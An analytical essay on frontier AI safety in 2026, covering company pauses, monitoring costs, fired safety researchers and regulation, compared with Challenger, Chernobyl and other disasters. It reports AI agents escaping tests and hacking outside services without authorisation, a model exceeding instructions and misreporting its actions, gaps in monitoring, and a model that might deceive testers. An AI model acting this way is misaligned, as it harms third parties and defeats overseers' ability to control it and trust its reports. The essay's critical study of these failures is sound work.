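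Anthropic published its decision to withdraw its promise to pause and defended it on grounds of public safety, so the decision was not amoral calculation in the sense of secretly trading other people's lives for profit. Whether it sacrificed safety depends on whether a pause by one company was ever a workable remedy. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that slows down mostly just lets another team win, which supports Anthropic's decision. But a promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was raising what it stood to lose. Nine months later the company delayed a model by at least six weeks although, by its chief executive's account, American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, so a short pause was possible without a large lead.

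### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a controlled test. They hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

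OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The July failure happened during a safety test, so the question is less whether OpenAI skipped tests to save time than why nobody stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Within weeks of the incident, it required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for success at tasks) with its more capable models. Since OpenAI could make this change so quickly, the broader monitoring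 was probably technically feasible before the incident.

It was not free, however. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If the total is fixed, the models' share falls to

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%,

a loss of about 17%. After some 84 days (14 ÷ 0.167), this loss is as large as if all the monitored work had stopped for two weeks. Safety measures that run all the time can therefore cost more than a pause that makes headlines.

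Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it rejected wider monitoring because of this cost. It may instead have misjudged which work was dangerous. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him describing a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." These are allegations, but the lawsuit may bring out internal documents, as litigation did with the oil companies.

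### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework. This time a failure prompted the revision, which by Barkett's test is a better sign than if a competitor's move had prompted it.

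Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although it had concluded that the model reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own framework. It restricted what the public version would do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

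OpenAI's August safeguards failed on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert. If this alert was of that kind, staff took several times too long to pause the run.

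OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, three weeks later.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After July it had cut many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging. Its testers found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. In hindsight, it restarted its largest training run too soon in August, and it could have looked for these weaknesses before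 the restart instead of after a second escape.

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its instructions without asking and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) "there's a trade-off". Mint describes the trade-off as being between persisting with hard tasks and staying within the model's authority. Customers want a model that persists, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold.

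Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no specific incident prompted the decision, and the delay could last longer if safety work was not far enough along by January.

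| What stopped | For how long | Known cost | Before or after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, by 18 August | "Great cost and delays", no figure | After |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Not published | After |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not published | After |
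| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Lost ground to rivals, no figure | After |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release cancelled | A product | Before release |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | No specific incident |

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI shelved a nearly finished product, which neither NASA nor Boeing did. But most of the stoppages followed an escape, and the other two happened under intense public scrutiny. All were short, and the companies decided when to end them. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its safeguards in use, but the two groups had not verified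 the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price that day, so the rise is poor evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders would punish any delay.

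### The people who objected

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His main fear was of AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

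Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, according to Alexander, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But he objected to the whole race, whereas Boisjoly warned about a specific joint, temperature and launch, so anyone could later check whether Boisjoly was right. Coxon's resignation shows what a well-placed employee believed, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic rejected any particular safety measure.

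OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could be more serious, but the facts are in dispute. It dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, the day training resumed. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI began investigating after an article appeared about an Astra design that makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see.

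All three worked on keeping that reasoning visible, and all deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the July incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not say what the breach was.

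A company can have good reasons to protect its designs and cannot always publish the results of a personnel investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to stop admitting outside evaluators, but so far it has not. In November it signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as source code, training data and unreleased models.

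### Asking to be slowed down together

Many people at these companies say they want to go more slowly but cannot do so alone. In July more than 1,000 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier laboratories.

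On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also supported the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* lists Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who want to keep going at full speed.

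President Trump refused to slow development. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when giving access to the four groups of evaluators. It does not limit how fast anyone may train a model.

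AI developers also face financial pressure to keep expanding. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and investors will want a return on it. Kokotajlo told her that AI cannot be scaled up safely and that the companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks people can work out how to scale it up safely.

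By November the companies were making more specific proposals. On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. One reason they gave for common standards was that the September pause had put them at a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of production pressure because it comes from a company's own leaders. It also supports their case for common rules, so they had some reason to stress it.

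They suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The results are hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts it in the same way. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss the abilities that caused trouble in July. OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

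Amodei called for laws in a second essay published the same day. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, and authorities to have the power to block its release. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei thinks the law should require. The difference is a rough measure of how much safety is lost to competition.

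### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The delays the EU agreed to in 2026 affect other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.

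California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

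The American laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. A developer needs no one's permission to start training a model, and no state inspector can stop a run that looks dangerous. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers would then have to show that continuing is safe, much as the 1938 drug law made manufacturers show that their medicines were safe. For now, the proposal is a guideline that OpenAI is writing for itself, and the company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star".

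### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. Some think the warnings help sell the products by making them seem powerful. Others think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The most common suspicion is that the companies want rules that only large, well-connected firms can meet. Critics of Amodei's September essay made a similar point about competition, according to Asianet Newsable.

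Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have campaigned about the danger since 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. Alexander also notes that Amodei discussed the risk in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry.

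Some details of his argument are imprecise. For example, he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after mentioning that Hinton had left Google. But his main point holds, because someone who expressed a fear in 2013 could not have invented it to promote a company he founded in 2021. This does not answer the sceptics' concern about regulation, since someone can sincerely fear AI and still favour the rules that suit his own company, perhaps without noticing. Legislators should therefore examine who benefits from each proposed rule, whatever they think of the proposer's motives.

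If the warnings are sincere, the companies' conduct is harder to excuse. An executive who exaggerates a danger to attract customers may not think he is putting anyone at risk, but these executives say they think they are. Thompson observes that most of them publish their warnings and then go back to building more powerful AI. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He may be right that a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one, but every developer in the race can make the same argument about the others.

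## How far do these cases apply to advanced AI?

Outsiders cannot read most of the internal records that would show whether AI companies neglect safety. Several researchers therefore argue by analogy, checking whether AI companies have the same conditions that preceded past disasters.

### Arguments from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed argument of this kind. They studied Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and found four mechanisms:

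- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of an accident as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from those who could act on it, simply because large organisations divide up their work and pass reports through several layers.
- Independent oversight erodes when a regulator comes to trust a company instead of checking it.

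Three Mile Island illustrates structural secrecy. Its operators had long handled minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open in 1979 and the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. Information that would have helped them had never reached anyone who could use it.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies show all four mechanisms at once. The companies treat uneventful releases and good results on standard tests as signs of safety. They also write, run and enforce the evaluations meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. And they have less experience than Boeing, which had been building 737s for five decades, while no leading AI laboratory is much more than a decade old.

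The historical half of this argument is much better supported than the half about AI, which relies on published policies, resignations and other researchers' work. Barkett and colleagues admit that the same evidence would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are safe, and push responsibility down to operators. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a measure of medical need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, it underestimated how ill they were.

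That example concerns harm that has already happened, which Kroll and colleagues want people to focus on. They reject the study of catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, so their paper offers little direct support to people who fear extinction. They also wrongly claim that investigators of Chernobyl found no operator deviation from procedure. INSAG-7 faulted the operators for running the reactor with too small a margin of control rods. Kroll and colleagues' broader point still holds, because the rods themselves behaved as designed.

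*Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) compares AI with the early civilian nuclear industry. It finds opaque technology, geopolitical haste, weak early regulation and suppressed warnings in both, and concludes that catastrophic failures come from institutions rather than chance. One disaster is a narrow basis for such a general claim. The American nuclear industry also had opaque technology and weak early oversight, yet its worst accident killed nobody directly. Institutions may explain why a company ignores a fault, but the harm that follows depends largely on the physics of the machine.

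### The chief executive and the "best case"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, says the head of an AI company told him that the best case would be "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate AI. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell directly. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* gives a fuller version from a podcast interview with Russell. In it, the executive expected that without such a disaster, governments would not act until something larger and irreversible happened.

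This evidence is second-hand, and Russell has not named the executive, so nobody can check the words or ask what the speaker meant. At most, the remark shows that one executive was very pessimistic about governments. Gilman goes too far when he infers that the industry's leadership as a whole has accepted that a disaster is needed.

The prediction is also doubtful. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the hacking abilities it showed in tests, though the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell also told Gilman that the White House had begun quiet talks with AI companies about a system like the FDA's. If these accounts are right, a government can act on alarming test results before anyone dies, at least briefly.

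A disaster would not necessarily lead to good rules either. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* uses the same comparison to warn that an accident could turn the public against AI and halt useful work. Futurism's *Blast Radius* quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who fears an equivalent of the Hindenburg fire, after which the public lost interest in airships. Just Security cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American reactor orders were already collapsing before the accident, so the figure probably overstates the accident's effect.

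### Do experts understand the hazard and agree about it?

On this point, AI most resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974, when biologists worried about a danger that nobody had demonstrated and disagreed about whether it existed. But biologists could expose mice to the altered bacteria and count how many became infected. AI researchers can test whether a model can break into a computer, but they have no agreed experiment to show whether a much more capable model would remain under control.

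Reactor designers had a theory as well as experiments, so they could calculate how much reactivity boiling water would add and compare it with the level at which the chain reaction runs away. No agreed theory gives a comparable limit for an AI system, so engineers cannot use such a calculation to show that a system is dangerous or safe.

Russell's comparison with nuclear power shows what can go wrong without one. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and some of their engineers at 60–70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". But even certain extinction would be only

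1 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 10 million

times the nuclear limit, and a 20% risk would be 2 million times. He was also comparing an annual limit with guesses that cover no stated period. His point that society tolerates far less risk from reactors is reasonable, but the ratio means little. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel, thought catastrophe unlikely within five years.

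AI also differs from most of the earlier cases in that the heads of the companies give the warnings themselves. Exxon's chief executives publicly disparaged climate models, and Soviet designers let reactor operators believe that the emergency system would work. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton is pleased with Anthropic for warning about its own technology. Legislators therefore cannot claim that they were not warned. However, Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else.

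AI executives' openness about the risks makes prevention easier, but the lack of a theory of how AI systems fail makes it harder. When an executive warns that AI may escape human control, a regulator still doesn't know which system to stop or when. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the Challenger launch was more specific, because he could name the joint that might fail and the temperature that made failure more likely.

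### Who bears the harm?

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on AI and the law, calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI. A severe accident in either industry could cost more than the company is worth, which would leave the public with most of the loss. But a nuclear accident also destroys the owner's reactor, whereas an AI company whose model attacks someone else's computers still has the model and can keep selling it.

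This problem remains even when the danger is extinction. An executive who risks everyone's life also risks his own, but his is one of about eight billion. He bears a tiny share of the loss, while he and his shareholders receive a large share of the profit if all goes well.

### Do small failures come first?

Like the erosion of Challenger's O-rings, the escapes of 2026 did limited harm and gave engineers a chance to correct the problem. AI companies have been more open than the Soviet ministry that kept the causes of the 1975 Leningrad accident from other operators.

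But NASA's engineers saw the same joint fail repeatedly and could measure how deep the damage went. AI developers replace their models so often that a fault in one may reveal little about the next. A model that learned to deceive its testers might also produce fewer warnings as it became more dangerous. Developers should therefore investigate every small failure, but they can't count on these failures to give them enough warning.

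### Can anyone undo the harm?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, much as aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX while Boeing repaired its software. If the company has published the model's weights, the files that contain what the model learned, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall every copy. A model released this way is more like carbon dioxide, which stays in the air after emissions stop.

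Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure for investigators to explain. After Chernobyl, engineers were able to fix the other RBMK reactors because those reactors, and the people who understood them, had survived the accident.

### Can outsiders check compliance?

Boeing is the nearest comparison for a single AI company, because the FAA depended on Boeing to report design changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes AI companies as defining safety, testing themselves against their own definition and interpreting the results. Its claim that no institution could make a company withdraw or delay a model dates from April 2026 and is no longer true, given the Commerce Department's order in the summer and the European Commission's powers since August.

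At the international level, AI is usually compared with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them suggest controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects with a limited number of suppliers. However, the same chips also run ordinary services, and nobody can tell what they are training by counting them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights.

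Hatz argues that even a failed nuclear precedent can be useful. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Chinese government would probably raise the same objection to a proposal to freeze AI while American companies lead. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

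### How fast does the technology change?

Recombinant DNA is again the best match. Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974, and within three years laboratories were racing to make insulin. AI companies are already competing at full commercial scale, and they replace their products faster. Governments took about eight years after Chernobyl to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and a company that released a major model every six months would release 16 in that time.

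Rapid technological change is a greater problem for rules that specify a design than for rules that specify who must prove what. The 1938 drug law put the burden of proof on the seller, so Kelsey could apply it 22 years later to thalidomide, a drug unknown when the law was passed.

### Three objections

Researchers chose these cases because they ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias, which is a serious problem for the four mechanisms. They cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalization in every industry examined: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as support for the mechanisms, but it also suggests that the mechanisms are common in organisations that never have a catastrophe. Finding them at an AI company is therefore a reason to inspect it more closely, but it is a poor basis for predicting disaster.

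A second objection comes from nuclear policy, where Hinderstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, warns against drawing too much from Chernobyl even when judging nuclear power. Only seven RBMKs still operate, all with safety upgrades, and newer reactor designs rely more on the laws of physics than on human intervention. The technical lessons must apply even less to software. An opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima agrees that AI systems fail differently from reactors, but argues that in both cases institutions cannot keep up with the technology. Hinderstein's account supports this distinction, since she finds secrecy, known but uncorrected faults and weak enforcement at Fukushima too, although its reactors had a different design and a tsunami set off the accident.

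The third objection is that AI is closer to ordinary software than to a reactor. Software companies release a product, watch for faults and repair them, and this usually works well. Kroll and colleagues describe how Google and other large companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept, which they call an error budget. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for 30 days is

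0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43 minutes.

If faults use up the 43 minutes, new features can wait until the service is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues use this example to argue that software companies can adopt the habits of other high-risk industries, so AI needs no exemption. But they point out that the method accepts some failure and works best where reliability serves the company's own interests.

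Fixing problems after release is a sensible approach to a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but it is much less suitable when the first failure can do great damage. In 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed millions of computers and disrupted transport and finance, even though engineers knew how to fix it. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, no later update could reverse the harm. The comparison with software therefore applies to most present uses of AI, but not to the few abilities that worry people most.

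### Would a licence work?

Russell wants developers to meet fixed conditions before releasing a model, as aircraft makers and drug companies must. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares these conditions to a barrier across a track that a developer may pass only after showing that its system is safe.

Licensing worked for medicines because regulators trusted their tests and the product they tested stayed the same. AI only partly meets these conditions. Evaluators can detect some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Developers also keep changing their models after release. A regulator could still demand evidence about specific dangers and refuse a licence when the evidence was poor. If it demanded proof of complete safety, it would have to refuse every applicant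 or accept paperwork that proved little.

A licence for release would also come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out in July during an internal test. Barkett and colleagues propose requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage of deployment, and giving the power to halt the process to someone independent of those who want to ship the product. Applying both requirements to training and internal testing as well would cover more of the risk.

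### Could AI companies inspect one another?

Live Science argues for an AI version of INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body. Musk has suggested that companies review one another's advanced models before release, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

INPO relied on the companies' fear of one another's accidents, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also stresses the role of the federal regulator that backed it. AI companies share some reputational risk, but they also compete for customers, and OpenAI's leaders complained that an 11-day pause had made them lose ground. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they risked much less than AI companies would by letting others inspect their operations.

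A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to emerge. Under pressure from other nuclear companies, the two abruptly settled. An AI body with the same incentive might improve safety while hiding the worst findings from the public. Live Science concedes that such a body could also become a cartel, and proposes that governments enforce its rules.

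Outside certifiers would help. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 study of technical measures for governing AI in use, rates self-regulation the weakest of four arrangements. Three of its 20 ratings for self-regulation are "Blocks", because those measures need a trusted third party to vouch for the results. The study defines self-regulation as having no such party, so it does not show that the industry could not create one. Having AI companies inspect one another is worth trying, but the AI industry lacks most of the conditions that gave INPO its influence.

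### Investigating accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with an anonymous system for reporting near misses like the one American aviation has. Just Security has proposed a central federal register of AI incidents.

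Investigators need a record of what happened and the power to obtain it. Software can log an AI model's actions in detail. Kroll and colleagues note that developers' tools also save every version of their code, although developers often don't record why they changed it. Access to such records is the weak point. METR and Redwood examined the July incident because OpenAI gave them access, whereas air accident investigators don't need a company's permission.

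This remedy suits AI best, because people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree on how an agent escaped from a test. It cannot prevent a first catastrophe that comes without earlier, smaller accidents, but legislators could create such a board without waiting for a theory of AI safety.

### Giving dissent some power

Thiokol's managers heard Boisjoly's objections and overruled him, so the right to speak is not enough. Barkett and colleagues would require companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them to someone outside the chain of command that is trying to meet the deadline. Kroll and colleagues add that appointing an official critic achieves little if others treat the role as a formality. Experiments with devil's advocates have found only limited effects when the dissent was not genuine.

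AI researchers have more bargaining power than Boisjoly did, because rival companies want to hire them. But those who resign may give up shares worth millions, and the company they leave loses an internal critic. California's ban on retaliation does not require anyone to act on a warning.

Kroll and colleagues think warnings have the most effect when the organisation has agreed in advance to let them decide the matter. Thiokol's engineers had to argue for a temperature limit in a phone call with NASA the night before the Challenger launch. An AI company could set its limits before a training run begins and let a safety team stop the run without asking the people who want it finished. The company would also have to ensure that staff followed these rules, since OpenAI already had rules for pausing when it was slow to stop a run in September.
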